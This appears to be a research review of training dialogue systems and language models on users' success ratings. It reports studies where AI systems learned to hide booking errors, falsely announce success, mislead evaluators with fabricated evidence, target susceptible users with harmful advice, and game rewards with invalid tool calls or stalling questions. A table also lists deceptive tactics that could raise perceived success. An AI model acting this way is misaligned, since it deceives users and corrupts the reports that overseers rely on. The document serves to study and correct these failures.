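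When the checker instead accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to open with it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the models' arithmetic stayed mostly sound but stopped improving at 64 percent correct, compared with 86 percent under an accurate checker. When the required word was "python", the models wrote imitation code with a made-up result, and accuracy fell below 1 percent. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often a behaviour occurs before training and whether it tends to accompany correct answers.

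Their results also show that a checker's error rate before training does not reliably predict how well training will work. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but led to worse results. By the same reasoning, a low f in a pilot trial does not guarantee a low f after training.

However, training with a flawed reward does not always teach models to exploit the flaw. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the tests for short programming problems accepted some wrong programs. Over 800 training steps, the models did not learn to produce more such programs, and their accuracy on new problems was unaffected.

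### Behaviours that could raise f

At least five things a system does in conversation could make an incomplete call seem complete. Each has a crude form that trial and error could produce and a selective form that depends on what the particular user believes.

| Behaviour | Why f might rise | Habit that trial and error could produce | Version that needs an estimate of the user's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
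| Confident wording | The user has less reason to doubt a wrong answer | A confident tone in every reply | Confidence only on points this user cannot check |
| Dropping confirmations | The user never hears what the system misheard | Fewer questions in every call | Skipping the questions whose answers this user would not miss |
| Announcing completion | The user treats the statement as evidence | A standard closing sentence | False announcements only to users likely to accept them |
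| Leaving out missing details | Nothing reminds the user of what is missing | Never raising a detail the user has not requested | Silence about the details this user has forgotten |
| Ending early | The user has less time to spot a gap | Saying goodbye after the first offer | Ending just before this user would notice the problem |

So none of the five requires the system to represent the user's beliefs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain why in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They studied language models that agree with users' false beliefs, but their theorem covers any behaviour. If a behaviour initially occurs in a fraction p of replies, a small amount of training changes that fraction in proportion to p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between replies with the behaviour and replies without it. A closing sentence such as "Your booking is complete" will therefore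 become more common if it already appears in some calls and those calls receive a higher average reward than the rest. If it appears in no calls, p is zero and this training does not make it more common.

A policy that relies on visible cues falls between the two forms. It might learn to say goodbye sooner when the caller has not mentioned a phone number. This looks like taking advantage of a forgetful caller, but it requires only a record of what the caller has said.

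Two of the behaviours, dropping confirmations and ending early, also save turns, so they can earn reward without affecting f. They may simply be efficient, but researchers need to check c to find out.

There is fairly direct evidence that rewarding the user's verdict encourages confident wording. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed language models to answer either assertively or cautiously, then compared crowd workers' error reports with their own careful checks of 300 examples for each type of error. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in the assertive answers. These workers were reading answers and marking individual errors, so the size of the effect on a caller's verdict is unknown.

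Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of feedback from people who see only part of what a system does. Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. If the person reading the log takes silence as a good sign, the assistant learns to hide failed installations. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, which occurs when a policy looks better than a reference policy and people overestimate it more than they overestimate the reference. The definition compares averages, so a dialogue system could meet it without intending to deceive anyone.

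They also define *overjustification*, in which a system accepts worse real performance to avoid being underestimated, for example by printing long logs that the user would rather not read. A telephone system would do this if it used turns to recite everything it had found so that callers would not wrongly report failure. They prove that, when what people see depends only on what actually happened, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of the two faults compared with a truly optimal policy.

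*Agent Incentives* (2021) addresses a related question, whether a system would control some variable as a means to its reward. In its example, a program that recommends content has an incentive to influence users' opinions because those opinions affect what they click. A system that learns from callers' key presses is in a similar position, since its moves affect what callers believe and their beliefs determine which key they press.

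### Objections

Users may learn from later consequences. Someone who arrives at a closed restaurant will trust the next recommendation less. Lang and colleagues show that a person who knew the system's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would not misjudge its average performance, although they consider this case unrealistic. Even that person's yes-or-no answers could be useless as a reward. A caller who knows that 64 percent of calls succeed, but cannot tell which, should guess "success" every time. Then t and f are both 1, and completing the task does not increase the reward.

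Consequences help more if the user sees them before giving a verdict. In Li and colleagues' study, the share of failed actions that simulated users accepted fell by 29 percentage points once they had seen what had changed on the website. If t stayed the same, that drop would add 5.8 turns to the value of a completed task. Gašić and colleagues similarly suggest watching whether callers go on to make a reservation.

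Early systems had too few options to exploit most of the gap between perceived and objective success, but they could still learn to favour short calls. The 2011 policy chose among eleven basic actions and left the wording to another component, so it could not have learned a confident tone. Favouring short calls needs only a choice between asking a question and not asking it, which even NJFun had. Simple systems may also learn to take more risks. *Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Learning from Failures*, a 2018 paper, reports that dialogue policies do this when the penalty for failure is lower. A reward based on callers' verdicts has much the same effect as lowering the penalty, since an incomplete call earns 20f points on average instead of none. Present-day assistants have far more options because a language model chooses every word.

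The most serious objection is that the three values of f come from separate trials, so the policies' behaviour may not have caused the differences. The random policy's figure of 10.8 turns is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 7 to 15, compared with about 4 to 7 for the simulator-trained policy.

The highest f also cannot be the result of rewarding callers' reports, because the policy that had it learned from a simulated user whose goal was known. The policy that learned from key presses had a lower f. Part of the rise in f may reflect a real benefit if better policies fail in smaller ways, because a caller who has the right pub but no postcode is better off than one who has no pub. The figures therefore support the claim that completion was worth less than 20 turns. They show how much a system could gain by raising f, but not that any system gained this way.

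### What an objective reward pays for

An objective reward has the same weakness if users want something other than the recorded goal. Let w be the share of users who get what they want, a the chance that the check passes their conversations, and b the chance that it passes the other conversations. The expected reward is 20[b + (a − b)w] − N. In a laboratory where callers adopt the assigned task as their own, a is 1 and b is 0. In Zhou and colleagues' study, if the participants' verdicts are taken as correct, a was about 0.62 and b about 0.66, so a reward from the automatic check would not have rewarded the system for giving participants what they wanted.

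The system never sees the recorded goal, but it can learn habits that tend to satisfy that goal, such as giving every detail whether or not the user wants it. Many researchers test dialogue systems on MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,400 written conversations about hotels, restaurants and similar services. Under the usual scoring, as described in *Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition* (2020), a conversation succeeds if the system gives all the requested information and any booking meets all the user's constraints. Extra information does not lower the score.

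*Resource Constrained Dialog Policy Learning via Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming* (2020) reports that making the system state the postcode, phone number and address whenever it named a venue raised success to 90.2 percent, above the best earlier system. The paper concludes that the success measure is incomplete. The usual reward would not penalize the added details either, because it deducts points for each turn, regardless of length.

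Other researchers have used this success rate as a reward. In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019), the system wrote new replies for recorded conversations, but the user's messages did not change, so an unwanted list of phone numbers could not make the user impatient.

Objective checks can also pass work that is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for AI systems to fix. For 28.5 percent of the sampled tasks, the attack found a wrong solution that passed the tests.

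Rewarding a system for meeting a recorded goal can also encourage it to overrule the user. Some of Li and colleagues' agents lost points because the user had asked them to stop before the final step. An agent trained on those scores would get a higher reward by placing the order anyway, but a user who noticed would probably report a failure.

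## What happened when systems were trained on the user's verdict?

Training a system on the user's verdict has usually produced more favorable verdicts. In some experiments objective success improved too, and in others it stayed the same or fell. Much of the difference depended on whether the person or program giving the verdict could see what had happened.

### The 2011 learning curve

After 680 calls, the Cambridge system that learned from callers' key presses performed almost as well as the simulator-trained policy, judging by callers' reports. Gašić and colleagues found that the remaining gap, averaged over the latest 400 calls, could have been due to chance. The result was notable because the simulated user had taken several person-years to build.

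The researchers then let the system keep learning for another 2,280 calls. To their surprise, success rose and fell slowly, with a period of about 1,500 calls, instead of leveling off. Reported success moved in step with partial and full completion in the early calls but diverged from both around call 1,500.

Poor speech recognition was one possible cause, since the recogniser made more mistakes in the later calls. To check, the researchers split the calls into two halves and estimated how the chance of a success report changed with the word error rate in each half. The second-half policy handled recognition errors significantly better than the first-half policy, and about as well as the simulator-trained policy. Recognition errors might therefore explain why reported success dipped while the policy was improving, but not why callers' reports diverged from the objective measures. The check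 also relied on callers' reports, whose reliability was in doubt, and the first half included the early calls in which the system was still acting almost at random.

That left the ratings themselves, so the researchers ran the simulation mentioned earlier to find out how much damage wrong ratings could do. Rewards that were wrong 30 percent of the time did much more harm than errors in understanding the user, which occurred at rates that varied at random between 0 and 50 percent. If the rates were spread evenly, they averaged about 25 percent, so the two kinds of error were about equally common. Wrong rewards probably do more harm because they misgrade every action in a dialogue, whereas a system that mishears an answer can ask again.

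Ratings and full completion also disagreed in 30 percent of the live calls compared. But callers mostly erred by rating incomplete calls as successes, while the simulation's errors seem to have been random, so it is only a rough model of the trial. The recorded calls give more direct evidence. A policy retrained only on the calls where the rating matched full completion did better with a simulated user than one retrained on all of them.

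Gašić and colleagues add that their learning method assumes the noise in the reward stays the same over time. In the trial it probably didn't, since callers overlooked more failures when the system behaved sensibly. This could produce a cycle. As the policy improved, the ratings would separate success from failure less well and stop guiding learning, so the policy would get worse until its failures were obvious enough for the ratings to be informative again. The trial can't confirm this, because it was a single run with room for barely two cycles, and runs with the simulated user fluctuated considerably even when there were no errors.

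In the trial, learning from callers' verdicts was unstable, and the verdicts stopped tracking task completion. The results don't show that the system learned to deceive callers. The policy had no control over the wording, and the researchers report no shift towards actions that would hide a failure.

### A booking assistant that hid its errors

Language models do control the wording. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained one on simulated user feedback in four settings. The booking assistant is the closest of these to the older dialogue systems. The user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket and supplies the details. The assistant calls a booking tool, which returns an error. In one example, the user wants three tickets to the musical *Hamilton* for their parents' anniversary,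 and the tool returns a database connection error. The user can't see this error, so they rely on the assistant to tell them that the booking failed.

The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. A second copy played the users and rated the assistant's messages from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if users had given a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as if they had given a thumbs-down. They then trained the model to make replies like those in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely.

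The simulated users tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, and within a few rounds the model learned to hide the error. Sometimes it told users that the booking had gone through. It also tried to talk them out of the trip, or kept asking for details as though nothing had gone wrong.

This experiment directly shows that a reward from the user's verdict can produce false successes. However, the tool always failed, so the share of completed tasks was fixed at zero and the model could raise its expected reward only by raising f, the chance that a user reports success after a failure. The experiment therefore shows what a system may do when it cannot complete the task, but not that it would pretend when it could. Letting some bookings succeed on a second attempt would test that. Williams and colleagues accept that a tool that always fails is unrealistic, but they wanted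 to establish that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it would.

The other main limit is that no real people took part. This matters less in the booking setting, because any user who cannot see the tool could be misled by the same false report. In another setting, users asked a chatbot for advice about problems such as gambling or smoking, and the researchers varied how many users would reward bad advice. When only 2 percent would, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving the others appropriate advice.

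The model needed little information to target susceptible users. In one variant with an even mix of users, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to treat people who liked red differently from people who liked blue. In another, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, and the model had to tell them apart from their later replies. It gave harmful advice in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of conversations with the others. A system can thus learn to behave differently with certain users from cues that correlate with a lenient verdict.

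Williams and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by mixing standard safety examples into the training data, but this helped little, even when the examples made up three quarters of it. Next, they used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to screen out conversations it judged harmful before training. For the booking assistant, the screening model was shown the tool's errors and told that hiding them was deceptive. The assistant then stopped reporting false bookings but learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The researchers found similar harmful behaviour in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the problem was not limited to one model.

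### Answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to judge a model's answers. They applied RLHF to two models of about seven billion parameters. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. The researchers hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who knew Python, to judge answers to 250 questions of each kind. The evaluators had three minutes for a story question and ten for a program, and they earned more for correct judgments. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

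Training used automated rewards, not these evaluators' judgments. For the stories, the reward came from models trained to predict human judgments, either of similar arguments or of chatbot replies in general. For the programs, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check code with a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
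|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. The last column is the counterpart of f. Wen and colleagues calculated it only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise cannot come from the model failing different questions. After training with the first reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

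The evaluators were as careful after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the stories both times and spent slightly longer on the programs, 558 seconds against 540 before training. For the stories, the trained model made up more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for true correctness, it became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

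A later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. The three inspected the code and reran part of the experiment, but they do not dispute that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Carroll was also a joint first author of the booking study.

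They found that the code cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), to fewer than 500 each. By their estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones and could only reward answers for sounding right. In their rerun of the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98 percent of its answers.

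Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model that had room for it, and had the model reason step by step. The reward and accuracy now rose together, and accuracy went from 49 to 72 percent. When they returned to the shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full story therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but other changes helped stop accuracy from falling as the reward rose.

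The rerun covered only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. Wen and colleagues consider it realistic for human evaluators to have limited information, since people often lack time to check a long source. That is true of many users, but a company training a model would normally avoid withholding the text it was supposed to read. The programming result is harder to dismiss. The experiment's code cut about 30 percent of the problem descriptions short and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense programs, but Chandna and colleagues did not test whether fixing this would change the outcome. Together, the two studies support the conclusion that people can become worse judges of a model trained to satisfy a poorly informed judge, which is a narrower claim than the original title makes.

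### Ratings before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, varied what the judge knew and kept the rest of the training similar. In their main setting, a customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products and then buys one or none. The chatbot knows the products' features, but the customer can't see them. The true value of the result is −1 if the customer buys a product that fails the requirement, 0 if they buy nothing, and otherwise the price of the cheapest product that meets the requirement divided by the price paid.

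The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation. They trained the other on ratings given after the judge had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the product had the requested feature. In both cases a larger language model played the customer, and the training set contained 10,000 comparisons between conversations.

When raters gave their ratings immediately, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true value fell and became negative. The chatbot learned, for example, to claim that two products had 8K resolution when none did. When raters saw the outcome before rating, satisfaction and true value rose together throughout training, and the trained chatbot told the customer that no product met the requirement. The same contrast appeared when the chatbots recommended restaurants or advised on courses.

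Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use chatbots of both kinds. Each person rated the service after deciding what to buy. Those who bought something learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
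| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. Among people using the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first rating did not correlate significantly with true value, but it did among people using the other chatbot.

The results rose together in one version because the judge could see failures, which lowers f and makes meeting the requirement worth more. The simulated outcome also did not depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gained nothing by raising the customer's hopes. The evidence is limited because the training ratings came from a model and the outcomes were simple facts about a product. People also tried only the two trained versions, so the fall in true value from the starting point was measured only in simulation.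 Satisfaction is broader than a report of task success, although the two should be close in a task with one firm requirement.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a follow-up, reports that training on immediate preferences made the chatbots' output more indifferent to the truth. It adds detail about how the chatbots changed, but it isn't an independent replication, since it reused the models from the earlier study.

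### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the clearest public account of a deployed system with user ratings in its reward. It describes the April 2025 update to GPT-4o as sycophantic, meaning that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable replies. It did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed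 the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Before release, automated tests of the update generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response.

The episode is weak evidence about task success. Users rated the model favourably while it got worse by OpenAI's own view of how its assistant should behave, but the company gave no figures on whether users got correct answers or finished their tasks more or less often. Agreement can produce a false success, for instance when an assistant approves a faulty plan and the user leaves satisfied. But a flattering reply can also contain a correct answer, and a user who gives that reply a thumbs-up has not misjudged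 the task. The episode shows that ratings can be a poor guide to a model's behaviour at full scale, but not how much they distort task completion.

### Other training on real users

Meta has reported gains from similar signals without a comparable failure. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether a user will give a reply a "love" reaction. Meta used this prediction as a reward, alongside separate objectives for helpfulness and safety, and love reactions rose by 28 percent in live tests that compared versions on different users. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes the same work as a live gain that came with pressure towards reward hacking, meaning that a system raises its score in ways its designers didn't intend. To counter this, the paper predicts several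 user behaviours over different periods instead of a single reaction, so that developers can see which behaviour a system is exploiting.

Meta was more cautious about training on users' verdicts in its social chat product, where users talk to invented characters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 generations of models. After the public launch, the researchers tested eight of them against a baseline, and seven increased users' engagement. Trained annotators supplied the main reward. The researchers considered user signals noisy even after heavy filtering, and in the end used predicted thumbs-ups and predicted continuation of the conversation only to select training examples. These chats have no task to complete, so the gains don't measure objective success.

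The closest live example to a task-oriented system is a coding assistant. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on customers' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. Cursor also runs the model through standard coding tests before each release to catch serious regressions.

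Keeping an edit is a stricter test than a thumbs-up, since the programmer may have run the code first. But programmers also keep code whose faults they haven't found, and Cursor typically receives their feedback within an hour. Jackson and colleagues argue that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want. In their results, users' verdicts and real usefulness plausibly rose together, but the figures include no check of whether the kept code was correct.

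Composer learned to exploit the reward, although the published examples involve gaps in the reward's rules, not customers' beliefs. Cursor at first left conversations with invalid tool calls out of the training data, so Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail and so avoided a low reward. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid calls as bad examples.

Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because part of its reward came from edits and it lost points for bad ones but not for code it had not written. The rate of edits fell until Cursor changed the reward. By contrast, the expected-reward formula predicts that a telephone system gains by asking fewer questions, because its reward deducts points for every turn. Small differences in the reward can therefore make a system ask more or fewer questions.

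### Agents that announce success

Many current agents report finishing work that they have not done, and a reward for convincing reports could be one cause. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training may reward apparent completion without reliably distinguishing it from actual completion. On easy training tasks, a model that has learned to claim completion behaves exactly like one that has learned to complete the task, and the two would differ only on tasks that take real effort. If judges prefer reports that sound complete, a model may even lose reward for admitting that its work is partial.

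The paper offers this as a possible explanation for its measurements, but other findings support only part of it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that judges took confident closing messages as evidence of completion regardless of the real outcome, so a reward from such judges would favour those messages. It also found higher rates of false claims on easier tasks, where agents stopped after little exploration, although the explanation would suggest the opposite. Researchers could test the explanation directly by training two copies of an agent on the same tasks, rewarding one on its final report and the other on a check of the finished work, and comparing how often each claims success on tasks it has failed.

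## Can the user's verdict be corrected before it is used as a reward?

The user's verdict can be partly corrected. Developers who know the user's goal can remove false successes from the training data. Those who don't can still smooth out careless ratings, but they need evidence from outside the conversation to correct users' general tendency to report success.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it removes | What it leaves |
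|---|---|---|---|
| Training only where the verdicts agree | The recorded goal and the user's report | Rewards for false successes | Unnoticed failures still cost the system nothing |
| Predicting success from the dialogue | Simulated dialogues with known goals | Users' forgetfulness, politeness and carelessness | Failures that leave no trace in the dialogue |
| Modelling ratings as noisy | Ratings from some users | Inconsistent ratings of similar dialogues | The lean towards reporting success |
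| Reweighting the ratings | Users' error rates, measured where the goal is known | The lean, while the rates hold | Changes in the rates during training |
| Checking what happened afterwards | Records of later events | Failures that surface later | Failures that never surface, and gaps in the check |

### Keeping only the dialogues where the verdicts agree

The Cambridge group's agreement filter keeps a call for training only if the caller's verdict matches the objective measure of success or failure. A developer who has the recorded goal could instead ignore the caller's verdict and reward objective success. But then the system would lose its 20 points whenever a paid caller forgot part of the task, as in the Yim Wah call. The filter drops such a call, so it has no effect on training.

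Gašić and colleagues first tried the idea on 1,952 calls from the 2011 trial, of which 1,362 passed the filter. The policy retrained on those calls did better than one retrained on all 1,952, despite having 30 percent less data. The researchers compared the two policies in 2,000 dialogues with a simulated user, at error rates from 0 to 50 percent. A simulated user's goal is known, so this comparison can measure objective success. The published results of the group's later trials of the filter with people apparently do not include that measure.

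In the 2013 trial, Gašić and colleagues applied the filter while the system was learning from live callers, and it kept 1,081 of 1,274 calls. The average reward rose smoothly, without the slow cycles of 2011, and reached the level of a policy trained on 10,000 simulated dialogues. The improvement can't all be attributed to the filter, because the researchers had also changed the learning method and increased the number of features describing the conversation from four to 129.

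They then used 410 new calls to test a policy trained on 1,000 live dialogues. Its success rate was 96.8 percent, compared with 93.5 and 91.2 percent for two policies trained in simulation. The results are labelled only "success", but in describing the set-up the researchers say they calculated success from callers' yes-or-no ratings and that an objective rating "can also be obtained". The 96.8 percent therefore appears to be perceived success.

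The 2011 error rates also cannot be used to estimate objective success from the 2013 figure. Callers in 2011 reported success in 94 percent of completed calls, so at that rate even a system that completed every task would have scored only 94 percent. The 2013 figure is higher, so the 2013 callers must have judged more generously or had fewer reasons to report failure.

The filter also leaves part of the incentive to hide failures. As before, let c be the share of tasks the system completes, and let t and f be the chances that a caller reports success on a complete and an incomplete task. The calls that pass the filter are the agreed successes, tc, and the agreed failures, (1 − f)(1 − c). The share of successes among them is

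tc / [tc + (1 − f)(1 − c)]

The system can raise this share by completing more tasks, but also by raising f, because each unnoticed failure drops out of the sample. If callers never noticed the failures an action caused, that action would seem to succeed every time. This matters for any method that averages the reward over the dialogues it keeps, as the Cambridge one roughly does.

The table applies the formula to the 2011 rates. These are calculations, not results that the researchers reported, and they hold for small changes.

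| | Value of one more completed task, in turns | Rise in completion worth as much as a 10-point rise in f |
|---|---|---|
| Policy learned online, callers' verdicts | 7.4 | 12 points |
| Policy learned online, filter | 16.3 | 6 points |
| Simulator-trained policy, callers' verdicts | 5.2 | 14 points |
| Simulator-trained policy, filter | 11.8 | 7 points |

The filter more than doubles the value of completing a task, bringing it much closer to the 20 turns it is worth under an accurate check. Hiding failures still increases the reward, but relative to the value of completing a task, the gain is about half what it was without the filter.

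### Predicting success from the dialogue

The filter doesn't work with real customers because nobody has recorded their goals. The success estimator in *Learning from Real Users* uses neither a recorded goal nor the caller's report during live training. It is a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary.

Each step is one exchange between the system and the caller, represented by 617 numbers. Of these, 575 hold the system's current estimate of what the caller wants and what the two have already discussed. The others represent the type of the caller's last utterance (21), the system's action (20) and how far the dialogue has gone (1). After the last exchange, the network estimates the probability that the dialogue succeeded. If this is above one half, the system receives the 20 points.

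The researchers trained the network on 18,000 simulated dialogues, each labelled by comparing the outcome with the simulated user's goal. The network then correctly labelled more than 93 percent of new simulated dialogues, including some with far more recognition errors than the training dialogues. A version trained on only 1,000 dialogues performed reasonably well.

Simulated users ask for everything in their goal, so a simulated dialogue meets the goal exactly when the system answers every request. A network trained on labels for meeting the goal can therefore learn to recognise whether the system answered every request. It should count the Yim Wah call as a success, since the system answered everything the caller asked. The reward is then unaffected by the caller's lapses of memory, or by any wish to be polite or to protect a payment.

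The network cannot correct an error that the system itself has missed. If the recogniser confidently turns "any price" into "cheap", the record shows a caller who wanted a cheap restaurant and got one. The network may learn that patterns such as repeated confirmations tend to accompany failure. But a system that asks fewer questions collects less evidence of its own mistakes, so training on this reward might still favour dropping confirmations.

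The accuracy figure comes from simulated dialogues, which fail differently from real ones. In their 2018 article, Su and colleagues found that most failed simulated dialogues ran to the 30-turn limit, whereas real callers gave up as soon as they lost patience. An estimator that associates failure with length could mistake an early hang-up for a quick success.

In a live comparison, crowd workers trained three policies with the estimator and three with the filter. The estimator used all of its 500 dialogues, while the filter needed about 850 to obtain 500 usable ones. In 300 test calls for each method, callers reported success in 89.5 percent with the estimator and 84.9 percent with the filter, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers did not report objective success because callers often strayed from the task, so the trial can't show whether either method led to more completed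 tasks.

### Allowing for noise in users' ratings

Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, wanted to avoid building a simulator as well. Their reward model learns from callers' reports while the policy learns from the reward model.

It starts by condensing each dialogue into 64 numbers. A network learned to do this on 8,565 recorded calls by trying to rebuild each call from its summary, which requires no success labels. The summaries then go to a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the value of a new case from known cases and gives more weight to similar ones. It also measures its own uncertainty, which is low near many consistent cases and high far from any. The similarity between two dialogues with summaries d and d′ is

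k(d, d′) = p² exp(−‖d − d′‖² / 2l²) + σₙ²

Here l sets how close two summaries must be to count as similar, and p sets how widely the underlying success score can vary. The noise term, σₙ², applies only when a dialogue is compared with itself. It lets one rating differ from the ratings of similar dialogues without pulling the estimate far towards that rating.

After each call, the model estimates the probability that the caller would report success. If the probability is between 0.15 and 0.85, the system asks the caller, uses the answer as the reward and adds it to the model's data. Otherwise, it uses the model's prediction as the reward. Each policy needed only about 150 answers over 850 calls.

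Su and colleagues compared this model with three other rewards in the same restaurant system, training three policies with each.

| Source of the reward | Callers reporting success, dialogues 400–500 | Callers reporting success, dialogues 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement filter | 85.0% | not continued |
| Estimator trained on 1,000 simulated dialogues | 89.0% | not continued |
| Callers' reports | 90.7% | 87.1% |
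| Noise model | 91.7% | 90.9% |

Between dialogues 400 and 500, the results for the last three rewards were too close to tell apart. With longer training, the noise model did significantly better than callers' raw reports. This fits the finding that random errors in the reward harm learning, because the noise term is designed to reduce that harm.

But all four scores measure perceived success, which makes it hard to judge the filter by comparing them. A filter that denies credit for false successes should make them less frequent, but each one it prevents without completing the task lowers the score. As an invented example, suppose every caller whose task is completed reports success. A policy that completes 80 percent of tasks, and whose callers overlook a quarter of its failures, would score 85 percent. A policy that completes 70 percent, and whose callers overlook 70 percent of its failures,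 would score 91 percent. The first policy is better for callers but would come last in this table.

The filter's low score may simply be due to counting only the calls that passed it. The filter needed about 700 calls to obtain 500 usable ones, and the paper does not say whether the 85.0 percent covers all the calls or only the usable ones. Counting only the usable ones would leave out the false successes, which would remove many reports of success from the average. At the rates of the 2011 online trial, callers would report success in 77 percent of all calls but only 72 percent of those that passed the filter.

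A noise term also does not correct a consistent bias in the ratings. Averaging the ratings of similar calls estimates what callers typically report, which is correct only if their mistakes cancel out. Suppose 90 percent of callers report success when only a postcode is missing. After enough such calls, the model predicts success, stops requesting ratings and awards 20 points every time. Callers' own reports would have withheld the points in one call out of ten, so the model slightly increases the average reward for leaving out the postcode.

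The model's recorded predictions lean towards success. In the 2,096 calls where it did not request feedback, callers reported 204 failures, and the model identified only 52 percent of them. It almost never classified a reported success as a failure, so it predicted about 1,990 successes where callers reported 1,892. Su and colleagues attribute this bias to the scarcity of failures in the training data.

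Some of the roughly 98 overruled failure reports may have been false, in which case the model was right to overrule them. Under the simulator-trained policy of 2011, about one failure report in four was false. At that rate, about 51 of the 204 failure reports would be false, which could account for only about half of those overruled.

### Reweighting the ratings

Developers can correct a consistent bias in users' reports if they know its size. The correction that Wang, Liu and Li analyse replaces each report with a number chosen so that the errors cancel on average. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, and users report success in a fraction t of completed calls and f of incomplete ones, a report of success counts as (1 − f)/(t − f) and a report of failure as −f/(t − f). In the 2011 online trial, t was 0.94 and f was 0.57, which gives values of 1.16 and −1.54. A completed call then averages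 0.94 × 1.16 − 0.06 × 1.54 ≈ 1, and an incomplete one averages 0.57 × 1.16 − 0.43 × 1.54 ≈ 0.

Reweighting needs a sample of calls with recorded goals to measure t and f, and it works only while both stay constant. If f rose from 0.57 to 0.68, the level for the simulator-trained policy, and the developers kept the old weights, an incomplete call would average about 0.3 instead of 0, or 6 of the 20 points. Gašić and colleagues saw the need for a noise estimate that changes during training, but their proposal concerns the amount of noise, not its direction. Frequent new samples could keep the weights current, but a system that has learned to hide one type of failure would still be rewarded for it, because the average reward would be right across all incomplete calls but too high for that type.

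### What users do next

Developers can also look for signs of success after the conversation, such as whether the caller makes a reservation, as Gašić and colleagues suggested. People are unlikely to book a table out of politeness, so a booking is better evidence of the caller's opinion than a key press. But it is no better evidence that the system's information was correct, because someone wrongly told that a restaurant has wheelchair access will book it just as readily.

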